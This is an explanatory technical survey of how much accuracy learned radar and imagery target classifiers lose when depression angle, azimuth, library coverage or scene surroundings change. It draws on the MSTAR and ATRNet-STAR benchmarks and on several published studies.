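# How much accuracy learned radar and imagery target classifiers lose when operating conditions change

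## What does a target classifier see, and what counts as a change of operating conditions?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software assigns an object detected in sensor data to a target class, such as a type of tank. *Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (El-Darymli, Gill and colleagues, 2016) traces the term to an American military programme of the early 1980s for navigation and targeting at night. Civilian users now include fishery inspectors and managers of ship traffic. Most current systems learn from labelled images. Engineers then test the classifier by counting how often it assigns the right class to images that were not used in training.

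A target classifier's accuracy depends on how closely new images resemble the ones it was trained on. A classifier trained on images of vehicles in an open field may later be used on images of the same vehicles taken from a steeper angle, with different equipment on the hull, beside a wall, or with another radar. Researchers have measured the resulting losses in accuracy since the 1990s. Much of this work uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes collected along a flight path into an image of the ground and works at night and through cloud. Other studies use electro-optical (EO) imagery, which comes from visible-light or infrared cameras.

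### How a radar image forms

An aircraft, drone or satellite flies past the scene and sends radio pulses out to one side. Each echo's delay gives the distance to whatever reflected it, called the range, which is one axis of the image. The other axis, cross-range, runs along the flight path. An antenna small enough to fly cannot separate two vehicles standing side by side several kilometres away, so the processor combines echoes from many points on the path, as if one antenna as long as that stretch of path had received them.

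The range resolution of a SAR image is c/2B, where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth of the pulse, so a bandwidth of 1,200 MHz separates points 12.5 cm apart. Cross-range resolution is λ/2Δθ, where λ is the wavelength and Δθ is the angle the radar sweeps around the target while it records. At a wavelength of 3 cm, resolving 0.3 m detail requires a sweep of about 3°. Neither formula depends on distance, so a target stays the same size in a SAR image however far away the sensor is.

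A radar image of a vehicle looks little like the vehicle. Metal surfaces reflect microwaves much as a mirror reflects light, so most of the energy bounces away from the radar. Strong echoes come back only from corners, edges and plates that happen to face it. Radar engineers call these spots scattering centres. A simulation in *Understanding Synthetic Aperture Radar Images* shows a tank-like vehicle at 3 m resolution as a lopsided blob with hardly any structure. At 0.75 m, the same vehicle appears as four bright scatterers that dominate the return.

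A common model, which Kechagias-Stamatis (2020) sets out in a survey of SAR recognition methods, writes the whole echo as a sum over scattering centres:

$$E(f,\varphi)=\sum_i A_i\left(\frac{jf}{f_c}\right)^{\alpha_i} e^{-j\frac{4\pi f}{c}(x_i\cos\varphi+y_i\sin\varphi)}\;\mathrm{sinc}\!\left(\frac{2\pi f}{c}L_i\sin(\varphi-\bar\varphi_i)\right)e^{-2\pi f\gamma_i\sin\varphi}$$

Here f is the radar frequency, f_c its centre value, and φ the azimuth, the direction around the vertical axis from which the sensor sees the target. Each scatterer has a strength A, a position (x, y), a length L and an orientation φ̄. The exponent α describes its shape (1 for a corner of three plates, 0 for a sphere), and γ describes how the echo of a point-like scatterer varies gently with angle. Small turns matter because of the sinc term, sin(u)/u, which first reaches zero where sin(φ − φ̄) = c/2fL. For a flat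 side 3 m long and a frequency of 9.6 GHz, that is 0.3° away from square-on. An image with 0.3 m detail uses only about 3° of sweep, so the side of a truck can be bright in one image and nearly invisible in another taken 5° further round.

Speckle adds a second sensitivity to angle. Several reflecting surfaces usually share one resolution cell, and their echoes reinforce or cancel each other depending on tiny differences in distance, which makes the image grainy. *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation* (Dudgeon, 1998), a study for MIT Lincoln Laboratory, notes that changing the angle of the incoming beam by a few degrees barely alters the target's geometry but significantly changes the speckle pattern. Speckle also grows in proportion to the signal. *SARATR-X-v2* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) writes each pixel as x = s·n, where s is the true reflectivity and n is a random factor with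 mean 1. In an intensity image that averages N independent looks, the variance of n is 1/N, so with a single look the standard deviation of a pixel equals its mean.

A target's height affects the radar image through shadow and layover. A vehicle blocks the radar's view of the ground behind it, so that ground returns no echo and appears dark. On level ground the shadow's length is h/tan δ, where h is the vehicle's height and δ is the depression angle, the angle below horizontal of the sensor's line of sight to the target. A van 2 m high casts a 7.5 m shadow at a depression angle of 15° and a 1.2 m shadow at 60°. Layover occurs because the radar sorts echoes by distance. The top of a tall object is closer to the sensor than its base, so it appears in front of the base in the image, and the crown of a tree can overlap a car parked on the radar's side of it.

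A visible-light camera records reflected light, and a thermal infrared camera records emitted heat. Unlike radar, both sort incoming radiation by direction instead of distance, so a vehicle keeps its familiar outline, looks smaller as it moves away, and shows no layover or radar speckle. In Kechagias-Stamatis's comparison, visible-light cameras need daylight, infrared cameras work day and night, and radar has a much longer range than either but reveals its own position. Learned EO classifiers are vulnerable to changes in lighting and engine temperature, among other things, but a turn of a few degrees usually moves the features in a photograph only slightly, while it may make a radar feature disappear.

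### From image to class label

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, trace the usual processing chain to Lincoln Laboratory in 1993. A fast detector searches the large image for possible targets, and a second step removes natural clutter. The software then cuts out a chip, a small image around one target, and a classifier names the target's class. Most benchmark figures for classification measure only this last step. The experimenters start with chips known to contain one target, so the scores leave out errors the detector would have made, such as missing a vehicle or cutting it in half.

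The oldest classifiers for this step compare the chip with stored reference images, or templates, and return the label of the best match. Nearest-neighbour classifiers do the same with lists of measured features. Dudgeon reports that template matching works well when the target's appearance is known, the background is statistically uniform, and the target covers enough pixels, usually at least 50 to 100. The stored templates must cover all the target's orientations and the main positions of its movable parts.

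A convolutional network replaces the stored images with layers of small filters. Training adjusts the filters until their combined output separates the classes. ConvNeXt, a 2022 design, is the convolutional network used most often in recent SAR experiments on changed conditions. Transformers cut the image into patches and learn which patches to weigh together. They have fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks and tend to need more training data.

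Because labelled SAR images are scarce, some models train first on unlabelled ones. The best known is SARATR-X. According to *Data-Efficient ConvNeXt Pretraining for High-Resolution Sentinel-1 GRD SAR Representation Learning* (2026), it first learned to fill in hidden parts of ordinary photographs, then to predict brightness gradients at several scales in hidden parts of SAR target images. *SAMBA* (2026) also trains on photographs before radar images. Li and colleagues explain that gradients are better to predict than raw pixels because even a model that predicted the true reflectivity perfectly would have an error of s²·Var(n) at every pixel, where s is the reflectivity and n is the speckle. Training on pixels therefore partly rewards the model for reproducing speckle. After pretraining, engineers fine-tune the network on labelled chips, as they would any other network.

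### What an accuracy figure measures

Accuracy is the fraction of test chips that the classifier labels correctly. A confusion matrix shows how many chips of each true class (rows) the classifier assigned to each predicted class (columns). This breakdown matters because overall accuracy can hide poor performance on individual classes. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that is always right on nine and always wrong on the tenth has an accuracy of 90%.

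Chance level is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 10% for ten equally common classes and 2.5% for forty. On a forty-class test, a classifier with 25% accuracy does ten times better than chance, although it is still too inaccurate for any operator to use. On a ten-class test, the same accuracy is only 2.5 times chance, and the classifier has kept little of what it learned.

Nearly all the classifiers in these experiments must choose one of the classes they know, so they label a confuser, an object that belongs to none of those classes, as a known vehicle. Standard test sets contain no confusers, so standard accuracy doesn't count these errors. Forced choice also distorts errors among known classes. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, found that vehicles without training images at a distant test angle were mostly misclassified as other vehicles that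 had them. El-Darymli and colleagues allow for a final stage that rejects confusers, but a system with that stage needs a measure that also counts false alarms.

### Operating conditions, standard and extended

An operating condition is any property of the target, scene or sensor that affects the image and can differ between training and use. The target group includes articulation, which is a change in the position of movable parts, such as a turned turret. It also includes configuration variants, such as another example of the same vehicle type or the same vehicle with different equipment fitted. Dudgeon lists fuel drums, towing cables, toolboxes, shovels and wheel chocks as such equipment, and a truck may be loaded or empty, with or without its canvas roof. The scene group includes the ground, neighbouring objects and anything that hides the target. The sensor group includes depression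 angle, band, polarization and resolution. The groups overlap. Dudgeon treats camouflage netting as part of the target's configuration, while Zhou and colleagues treat camouflage as part of the environment, and azimuth depends as much on how the vehicle is parked as on where the aircraft flies.

Much of this vocabulary comes from MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), an American military research programme of the 1990s. To reflect a real battlefield, the programme planned to test its algorithms under the conditions listed in *MSTAR extended operating conditions* (Keydel, Lee and Moore, 1996): every azimuth over a range of depression angles, changes in squint (how far the beam points ahead of or behind the perpendicular to the flight path), articulation and configuration, obscuration by occlusion or layover, and variation among vehicles of one class.

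The same tutorial explains why MSTAR chose model-based recognition. A model-based system holds a three-dimensional description of each vehicle. It forms a hypothesis, say a T-72 seen from the left with its turret turned by 30°, computes the radar image this would produce, and compares that prediction with the chip. If the match is poor, it tries another hypothesis. Nobody needs to have imaged the vehicle in that situation beforehand. Keydel and colleagues argued that a system relying on measured examples is limited to the situations in its database.

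A simple calculation supports the model-based approach. Imaging one vehicle every 5° of azimuth at four depression angles, with ten pieces of equipment that may each be present or absent, produces 72 × 4 × 1,024, or about 295,000 images. Varying the turret angle or tree cover would add more. But the model-based approach makes the system more complex, and its predictions are only as good as the vehicle models and the simulation of their echoes.

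Most researchers have since trained networks on measured images instead. Keydel's argument applies less directly to these networks than to template libraries, because a network does not look up stored images and may learn features that remain useful when conditions change. The experiments on changed conditions test whether it does.

Test set-ups come in two kinds. Under a standard operating condition (SOC), training and test images come from nearly the same conditions. Under an extended operating condition (EOC), at least one condition differs markedly. What counts as "nearly the same" is a matter of convention, and the conventions vary. Kechagias-Stamatis counted more than 17 SOC set-ups and more than 33 EOC set-ups on MSTAR data alone, so the "EOC accuracy" reported in two papers may come from quite different tests. Kechagias-Stamatis also objects that researchers know the test images in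 advance, which makes the evaluation unrealistic.

### The two main measured datasets

More than half of the studies in the field still rely on the dataset from the MSTAR programme, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025). Its usual form has ten classes: the tanks T-62 and T-72, the infantry fighting vehicle BMP-2, the armoured carriers BTR-60 and BTR-70, the scout car BRDM-2, the howitzer 2S1, the anti-aircraft gun ZSU-23-4, the truck ZIL-131 and the bulldozer D7. An airborne X-band radar (wavelength about 3 cm) recorded them at 0.3 m resolution in one polarization, with images roughly every degree of azimuth. Each vehicle is in the centre of its image chip. The collection covered three grassland sites, but most of the public images come from one of them.

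In the standard test, researchers train on images taken at a depression angle of 17° and test on images taken at 15°. The full version has 3,671 training chips and 3,203 test chips. Deep networks now reach about 99% accuracy. Shaya measured 99.1% for both ConvNeXt and SARATR-X, or about 29 misclassified chips each. Random guessing would score 10%, but always answering "BMP-2" would score 18% because BMP-2 and T-72 are the most common classes.

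This test is easier than it sounds because the training images show every vehicle in it, on much the same ground, from 2° higher up. The serial numbers in Kechagias-Stamatis's inventory show that the same fourteen individual vehicles appear at both angles. For larger changes of angle, the commonly used sets contain images at 30° and 45° for only three of the ten classes.

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. It contains 40 types of civilian vehicle: 13 cars, 8 buses and vans, 15 trucks and 4 special vehicles. Drones recorded the vehicles at depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°, with a resolution of 0.12 to 0.15 m. The drones used X band and the shorter-wavelength Ku band, with all four combinations of horizontal (H) and vertical (V) polarization for the waves sent and received.

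Of the five scenes, sandstone and bare soil count as simple, while city, factory and woodland, with their walls and trees, count as complex. Coverage is uneven: only 11 of the 40 vehicle types appear in woodland and on bare soil, the city was imaged only in X band, and azimuths are sampled every 5° in the city but every 30° elsewhere. The vehicles sit off-centre in the chip by a random amount. Annotators could not label some heavily hidden vehicles, so the hardest cases are missing.

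ATRNet-STAR's headline total of 194,324 images counts each view twice, once in slant range, where distance is measured along the radar's line of sight, and once in ground range, after projection onto the ground. The ground-range set has 97,375 images and the slant-range set has 96,949. With each view counted once, ATRNet-STAR is 6.7 times as large as MSTAR and still by far the largest public set of its kind.

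It comes with seven fixed splits. The image counts below are for ground range, as Liu and colleagues publish them.

| Split | Training images | Test images | Difference between training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC-40 | 68,091 | 29,284 | None; random 70/30 division |
| SOC-50 | 18,071 | 17,603 | Little; adds MSTAR's ten classes |
| EOC-Scene | 19,584 | 77,791 | Simple scenes, then complex ones |
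| EOC-Depression | 24,361 | 73,014 | 15°, then 30°, 45° and 60° |
| EOC-Azimuth | 18,636 | 78,739 | Azimuths 0–60°, then 60–360° |
| EOC-Band | 27,711 | 27,763 | X band, then Ku band, without the city |
| EOC-Polarization | 24,361 | 73,014 | HH, then HV, VH and VV |

The depression and polarization splits have identical counts, but one of them looks like a mistake, because Shaya's tally by angle gives only 22,520 images at 15°. None of the five EOC splits changes the target itself, so the benchmark does not measure the effect of a change in configuration or articulation.

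The best networks do almost as well on SOC-40 as on MSTAR. Liu and colleagues report accuracies of 96.4% for SARATR-X, 96.0% for ConvNeXt, 91.7% for the older convolutional network ResNet34, and 76.4% for a plain transformer.

These baselines are probably too high. The split assigns individual chips at random, and Shaya warns that this puts near-duplicates, chips of the same vehicle at neighbouring azimuths, in both the training and test sets. Polarization makes this worse because each pass over a vehicle yields four images that share the viewpoint, the surroundings and the shadow. With 70% of all chips in the training set, about 97% of test chips will have at least one of the other three images from their pass there. The network can therefore score well by recognising the pass an image came from.

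Differences in training set size also widen the gap between SOC-40 and EOC scores. The EOC splits train on 19,000 to 28,000 images, while SOC-40 trains on 68,000. Liu and colleagues found on SOC-50 that accuracy falls steadily as the logarithm of the number of training images decreases, so some of the gap would appear even if no condition changed. In Shaya's work, ConvNeXt trained on 28,800 chips reached 90.8% on the SOC-40 test, about 5 points below the published figure. Subtracting an EOC score from 96% therefore overstates the accuracy lost to the changed condition by at least several points.

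## How much accuracy is lost when the radar looks from a different angle?

A vehicle's radar image changes with the depression angle δ even if nothing on the ground has moved. On flat ground, a vehicle of height h = 2.5 m casts a radar shadow of length h/tan δ, which shrinks as δ increases. Its layover, the shift of raised points towards the radar in the image, grows. Raising a reflecting point by h brings it closer to a distant radar by h·sin δ, and sliding it along the ground towards the radar by x brings it closer by x·cos δ, so both movements shorten the echo's delay equally when x = h·tan δ. In an image formed by assuming flat ground, the roof therefore appears h·tan δ closer to the radar than the wheels below it.

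| Depression angle | Shadow length | Shift of the roof towards the radar |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 9.3 m | 0.7 m |
| 17° | 8.2 m | 0.8 m |
| 30° | 4.3 m | 1.4 m |
| 45° | 2.5 m | 2.5 m |
| 60° | 1.4 m | 4.3 m |

When the radar looks down at 15°, a vehicle's roof appears almost above its wheels, and a long shadow preserves much of its outline. At 60° the shadow has nearly gone, and the roof appears 4.3 m closer to the radar than the wheels, about the length of a car. At a resolution of 0.15 m, the change from 15° to 60° shifts the roof 24 resolution cells relative to the wheels. Different corners and plates also face the radar, so the bright points in the image change.

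### Depression tests on MSTAR

The standard MSTAR test changes the viewing angle very little, training on images taken at a depression angle of 17° and testing at 15°. The roof of a vehicle 2.5 m tall shifts by 9 cm in the image, about a third of MSTAR's resolution, and its shadow lengthens by a seventh. In *A Multi-view CNN for SAR ATR*, Banas and Kreucher found the two sets so similar that they call the evaluation "overly optimistic".

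One common test of larger angle changes uses the three classes that have images at both 30° and 45° (2S1, BRDM-2 and ZSU-23-4). The training images are taken at 17° and the test images at 15°, 30° and 45°. Another test adds the T-72 and uses 1,151 test images, all taken at 30°. Random guessing would score 33% on the first test and 25% on the second.

These small class sets make the tests easy. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition*, deliberately mislabelled 20% of the training images. Their network, which combines the image with a list of 40 scattering centres, still scored 99.7% on the four-class test at 30°. An ordinary convolutional network with the same share of wrong labels scored 91.4%, better than its 86.4% on the standard ten-class test, so having fewer classes more than made up for the 13° change of angle.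 On the three-class test, accuracy tended to fall as the angle difference grew, and it fell faster when more of the labels were wrong.

*Physics Inspired Hybrid Attention for SAR Target Recognition* (2023) introduced a stricter version of the test. A single network is trained on all ten vehicles at a depression angle of 17°, then evaluated on several test sets. The depression-angle set combines 3,093 images of the three vehicles at 15°, 30° and 45°. The network can still choose any of the ten vehicles, so chance accuracy is 10%.

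Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a range of networks with this protocol in *Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition*, using 90% of the 17° images for training. KINN is their own design. MSNet is an earlier network that uses the phase of the radar signal as well as its strength. A-ConvNet is a small convolutional network that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2016. Fu and colleagues describe it as the first network in this field to learn its features from data, and it is still a common baseline.

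| Network | Standard test, ten classes at 15° | Three classes at 15°, 30° and 45° |
|---|---|---|
| KINN | 97.9% | 71.1% |
| EfficientViT-M0 | 98.0% | 65.1% |
| MSNet | 98.0% | 64.2% |
| A-ConvNet | 87.0% | 57.2% |
| EfficientNet | 94.0% | 44.3% |
| GhostNetV3 | 92.7% | 30.6% |

The pooled figures overstate accuracy under a large change in angle, because 822 of the images were taken at 15°, only 2° from the angle of the training images. If KINN was as accurate on the 15° images as on the standard test, it scored about 61% on the images at 30° and 45°. A-ConvNet's figures are probably too low, because it scored higher (92.5% and 62.8%) when Yang and colleagues gave it only half of the training images. This suggests that the training run behind the table went badly.

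Accuracy on the standard test is also a poor predictor of accuracy on the harder one. EfficientNet trails KINN by 4 points at 15° but by 27 points on the pooled set. GhostNetV3 would look acceptable on the standard test, but it misclassifies more than two thirds of the pooled images.

Even a small change of angle may reduce accuracy substantially with other vehicles and a finer resolution. In *Bottom-Up Scattering Information Perception Network for SAR target recognition*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used FAST-Vehicle, which covers nine military vehicles at 0.1 m resolution. They trained on about 230 images per class at 26° and tested at 31°, 37° and 45°. A-ConvNet scored 59.2%, 66.1% and 53.6% at those three angles. Their network was the best of the eleven they compared, with 77.8%, 80.0% and 58.8%. Chance level was 11%.

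It is hard to say how much of this is due to the angle. Zhao and colleagues give no score for test images at 26°, so there is no baseline for measuring a loss. All eleven networks also did better at 37° than at 31°, which a simple effect of angle would not produce. The date of the test images is also uncertain. Zhao and colleagues date all these images to July 2022 in their text but label the test images as March in a table. The text is probably right, since the class counts at 31° are identical to those of a July set in another of their experiments. The date matters because the best accuracy in that other experiment was 70.2% when only the month changed and the angle stayed at 31°.

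### Forty vehicles from 15° to 60°

ATRNet-STAR's depression-angle split avoids MSTAR's shortage of classes. Liu and colleagues trained networks at 15° and reported accuracy at each steeper angle. ConvNeXt did best, with 63.2% at 30°, 45.1% at 45° and 21.3% at 60°. SARATR-X scored 58.1%, 41.2% and 20.5%. Both scored about 96% on SOC-40, where the training images include all four angles. At 60°, both were about eight times as accurate as chance (2.5%).

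The older ResNet34 scored 55.9%, 38.3% and 17.4%, so several years of progress in network design added 4 points at the steepest angle. MS-CVNets, which uses phase, scored much lower than the others, at 39.2%, 19.2% and 8.1%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to phase being more sensitive than brightness to a change of geometry.

Detectors, which must find the vehicle as well as name it, lose even more accuracy. The usual measure is mean average precision, which summarises how many vehicles the detector finds and how many of its detections are correct. A detection counts as correct only if its predicted box overlaps the true one enough. The best of six detectors scored 57.3 out of 100 at 30°, 35.0 at 45° and 9.9 at 60°.

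*SAR-GTR* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the same split to test a network that extracts up to 40 scattering centres from each image, links them into a graph and learns from their properties and relative positions. Combined with an ordinary convolutional branch, the network scored 56.5%, 39.2% and 17.6% at the three angles, below ConvNeXt at each. Scattering centres correspond to physical parts of the vehicle, so they might be expected to survive a change of angle better than an image does, but Xiong and colleagues note that the number of centres in the image also changes with depression angle.

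### Training on one side of the vehicle

Azimuth changes are even harder. In the azimuth split, networks train on views between 0° and 60° and are tested on the same vehicles from every other direction. The best overall accuracy on this split in Liu and colleagues' benchmark is 29.0%, from the plain transformer, which has the lowest accuracy on SOC-40. ConvNeXt reaches 21.1%. The table gives accuracy by sector, with Xiong and colleagues' SAR-GTR in the last row.

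| Network | 60–120° | 120–180° | 180–240° | 240–300° | 300–360° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 34.4% | 26.4% | 20.8% | 20.3% | 44.4% |
| SARATR-X | 28.9% | 22.8% | 23.0% | 12.3% | 46.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 26.2% | 13.5% | 19.9% | 10.6% | 36.6% |
| ResNet34 | 22.1% | 8.5% | 17.4% | 7.9% | 27.5% |
| SAR-GTR | 35.8% | 22.3% | 23.1% | 21.0% | 33.7% |

Every network does best on the two sectors that border the training sector, where some images are only a few degrees from a training view. Symmetry might explain why the first four networks do so much better on 300–360° than on 60–120°, even though both border the training sector. Most vehicles look much the same from the left and the right. If 0° is the view of the nose or the tail, the 300–360° sector is roughly a mirror image of the training sector, with the view at 330° mirroring the view at 30°.

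Symmetry could also explain why ConvNeXt and ResNet34 partly recover at 180–240°. Rotating a vehicle by 180° leaves its rectangular outline at the same slant in the image, although the radar now illuminates the opposite end. The 240–300° sector, the worst for every network, has neither advantage. But the plain transformer does better at 120–180° than at 180–240°, which symmetry would not explain, and the benchmark has no test that isolates the effect.

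The split also tests how well a network learns from very few views. Views are 30° apart in every scene but the city, so a 60° sector contains only two or three directions. That is too few for a network to learn much about the side of a vehicle, whose echo can fade within a degree. A network trained on views every degree over the same sector might lose less accuracy, but no ATRNet-STAR experiment can show whether it would.

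### The same comparison with a fixed amount of data

Shaya held the amount of training data fixed to remove the effect of unequal training sets. Shaya trained ConvNeXt, which had been pretrained on photographs, on every combination of one, two or three of the four ATRNet-STAR depression angles, 14 combinations in all. Each combination had 230 chips per class, divided equally among its angles, with a tenth set aside for validation. Shaya then tested the network at every angle left out and averaged three training runs.

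The results for training at a single angle are below. The figures in brackets are validation scores at the training angle itself.

| Training angle | Test at 15° | Test at 30° | Test at 45° | Test at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | (88.0%) | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 30° | 58.5% | (87.8%) | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | (89.2%) | 41.6% |
| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | (82.8%) |

Across all 14 choices, mean accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% when it was 30° away and 26% when it was 45° away. Accuracy thus fell by 18 percentage points between 15° and 30°, and by another 13 between 30° and 45°. Near-duplicates of training images among the validation chips inflate the 83–89% accuracy at the training angle, which exaggerates the drop from there to 57% but does not affect the later drops.

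Accuracy depends on more than the size of the gap between training and test angles. Networks trained at one angle and tested 15° away scored between 41.6% (trained at 45°, tested at 60°) and 71.9% (trained at 45°, tested at 30°). Shaya suggests that shadow, layover and the dominant scatterers all change fastest at the steepest angles. The geometry supports this for layover but not for shadow. Between 45° and 60°, the roof of the 2.5 m vehicle shifts by 1.8 m and its shadow shortens by 1.1 m. Between 30° and 45°, where networks transfer best, the roof shifts by 1.1 m and the shadow shortens by 1.8 m. Between 15° and 30°, where accuracy is intermediate, the roof shifts by only 0.8 m and the shadow shortens by 5 m. A shift of the roof therefore seems to reduce accuracy more than an equal change in shadow length, though changes in the dominant scatterers may matter more than either.

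Extra training images appear to add little accuracy when they are taken at a different angle from the test images. Shaya's network trained on 8,280 chips at 15°, and the official benchmark's ConvNeXt trained on 24,361. ConvNeXt was 9 points more accurate at 30°, 4 points more accurate at 45° and no more accurate at 60°. The training recipes also differ, so this is only a rough estimate of what the extra images add.

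Spreading the same number of training chips over more angles did not help either. With a 15° gap between training and test angles, mean accuracy was 57.9% with one training angle, 57.5% with two and 56.3% with three. Training on both sides of the test angle made little difference. In tests at 45°, accuracy was 71.0% after training at 30° alone and 71.3% after training at 30° and 60°. Adding an angle farther from the test angle could lower accuracy, which fell to 63.9% after training at 15° and 30°.

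This result applies to a fixed total number of training images, but a real programme that flies at more angles usually collects more images. With three training angles, each class has about 77 chips at the nearest angle instead of 230. Shaya did not train a network on only the 77 chips per class from the nearest angle, so the experiment cannot show whether the images from the other angles were useless or made up for part of the shortage.

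### When only some vehicles are missing at an angle

In the experiments so far, the training set had no images at the test angle. A real reference library is more likely to cover most vehicles at most angles, with some gaps. Shaya simulated such a library with two depression angles. In the training set, 30 of the 40 classes had 115 chips at each angle, and the other ten had all 230 chips at the first angle. Shaya tested at the second angle and ran the experiment four times with a different group of ten, so that each class lacked training chips at the test angle once.

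| First angle → test angle | Accuracy if no class has images at the test angle | Accuracy on the ten missing classes | Accuracy on the other 30 classes | Missing-class chips named as one of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 89.5% |

The network classified the missing vehicles less accurately than when every vehicle was missing, although it had exactly as many training images of them. At a gap of 45°, accuracy on these vehicles fell from 22.4% to 9.0%, and in one group of ten it fell to 2.7%, which is chance level. When the network misclassified a missing vehicle, its answer was one of the 30 covered vehicles 98% of the time, compared with about three quarters of the time if its errors had been spread evenly.

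According to Shaya, the network learns to use the appearance of the angle as a clue to the class. Every training image at 60° shows one of the 30 vehicles covered at that angle, so when an image looks like 60°, the network treats those 30 as more likely and the other ten as less likely. This would be a sensible inference if the other ten were rarer at 60° in practice, but they are missing from the training images only because of which flights took place.

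The partial library makes ten vehicles almost unrecognisable at 60°, but reporting only overall accuracy, as is usual, would hide this. With equal numbers of images per class, overall accuracy would be about 54%, well above the 22.4% that the network scores when the library has no images at that angle for any class.

Shaya describes the wrong answers as confident identifications of other vehicles, but the published results count labels and include no measure of confidence. A threshold on the network's confidence might therefore catch some of these errors. The experiments are also limited to one network with one training recipe, a small number of chips per class, and three pairs of angles for the partial library. Because ATRNet-STAR's depression angles are 15° apart, the experiments did not test the smaller gaps that a well-planned library would have.

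### Remedies and their measured gains

Training on images from the test angle gives the largest measured gain. In the partial-library experiment, the 30 covered classes still had 230 training chips each, as in the earlier tests, but half came from the test angle. Accuracy on these classes was 68.6% at 60°, compared with 22.4% when all the chips came from 15°. At 45° it was 81.1%, compared with 41.0%. A little of this gain comes at the expense of the ten missing classes, because the network is biased towards the other 30, but most of it must come from the better match in angle.

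It is less clear how closely spaced a library's depression angles need to be. If they are 15° apart, an image taken between two of them is at most 7.5° from the nearest one. There is little evidence on how much accuracy is lost at that distance. MSTAR shows almost no loss at 2°, and FAST-Vehicle shows accuracies of 53% to 78% at 5°, with the uncertainties described above. Covering 15° to 60° in steps of 5° would take ten depression angles instead of four. The number of images would have to grow accordingly, because when the number of training images was fixed, Shaya's validation accuracy fell from 83–89% with one training angle to 71–77% with three.

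Combining views of a target from several azimuths improves accuracy. Banas and Kreucher built a network that extracts features from each view with A-ConvNet, keeps the strongest response for each feature across all views, and uses those responses to classify the vehicle. They trained it on simulated data and tested it on the 3,203 measured MSTAR chips at 15° depression. With a single view, it was right about 70% of the time. With twelve views 30° apart, accuracy rose to more than 95%, averaged over 50 training runs.

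Twelve views only 5° apart gave less than 90% accuracy, and eight such views gave just over 80%. Neighbouring views tend to share their errors. If twelve views each had an independent 70% chance of being right, at least six would be right 96% of the time, which is close to what the widely spaced views achieved. The total range of azimuths explained most of the differences between set-ups, followed by the number of views. Accuracy with 36 randomly chosen chips, irregularly spaced with gaps of up to 30°, was nearly the same as with the full set.

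Collecting twelve views 30° apart takes more flying time because the radar must fly a full circle around the target. Banas and Kreucher also kept the depression angle at 15° in both training and testing, so their gain does not directly apply when the training and testing depression angles differ. At 60°, views from all sides would have similarly short shadows and large layover, so a network trained at 15° could make the same mistake in each.

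Giving the network the depression angle as an input has so far improved accuracy very little. Yang and colleagues' KINN converts the angle into a grid of ones and zeros, divided by a line at that angle, and uses the grid to adjust a stored set of scatterer responses. The grid raised accuracy from 88.0% to 88.4%, while a grid of random numbers gave 88.1%. These figures appear to come from the standard test, where the angle changes by only 2°. A gain at larger angles would be surprising, because all the training images were taken at 17°, so the grid was always the same and the network could not learn what a different one means. A fair test would need training images from at least two angles.

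KINN's 7-point lead over MSNet on the pooled test therefore probably comes from the rest of its design. Better networks recover some of the accuracy lost to a small change in angle, but hardly any of the accuracy lost to a large one. Zhao and colleagues' network, which learns to divide a vehicle's image into parts, beat A-ConvNet on FAST-Vehicle by 19 points at 31° but by only 5 points at 45°. The best accuracy at 60° on ATRNet-STAR is 21.3%, from ConvNeXt.

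Shaya proposes sending an image to an analyst when its angle is far from the library angles for a candidate vehicle. The operator knows these angles, so the rule does not require a better network. Shaya has not tested it, and the partial-library results show that its success depends heavily on which vehicles count as candidates. If the system checks only the vehicle that the network names, the rule can miss most images from missing classes. At 60°, the network gave 89.5% of these images the name of a vehicle with library images at exactly that angle, so the angle gap would be zero and the rule would not flag them. With equal numbers of images per class, these errors would make up at least 23% of all answers that name a covered vehicle.

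If the system checks every vehicle the image could show, it will decline to identify any target at 60°, because the target could always be one of the ten vehicles missing from the library. The rule becomes useful when the operator can exclude vehicles on other grounds, such as the target's size or knowledge of what is in the area. Otherwise, a gap in the library for even one vehicle casts doubt on every identification at that angle.

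## How much of the score comes from the surroundings instead of the vehicle?

A chip shows a vehicle and the ground around it, and ordinary training does not restrict a network to using the vehicle. If each vehicle stood on its own patch of ground in both the training and the test images, the ground identifies the class, so a network can score well by learning the ground. It will then fail when the vehicle moves somewhere else. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut, and the appearance of a depression angle acted as one in the partial-library experiment.

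The public MSTAR images show flat grassland that looks too uniform to help identify a vehicle's class, but Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, point out that the height, density and water content of vegetation affect how the ground scatters radar waves. These properties can stay the same in a patch of grass between radar passes at 17° and 15°. Exactly how ground and class became linked in MSTAR remains unclear because, as Shaya notes, the collection details that might explain it are not public.

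### Early warnings from a second dataset

*ATR of Battlefield Targets by SAR* (Schumacher and Rosenbach, 2004) compared classification results on MSTAR with results on images of military vehicles from the British company QinetiQ. A different radar recorded the QinetiQ images in 2001. *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes them as more realistic than MSTAR's. The vehicles in the QinetiQ images are not centred, and their shadows lack sharp edges.

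Liu and colleagues add that the background clutter is stronger in the QinetiQ set, so the two sets differ in more than the link between ground and class. MSTAR's chips are already centered on the vehicle, whereas a system in use has to find the vehicle's center itself.

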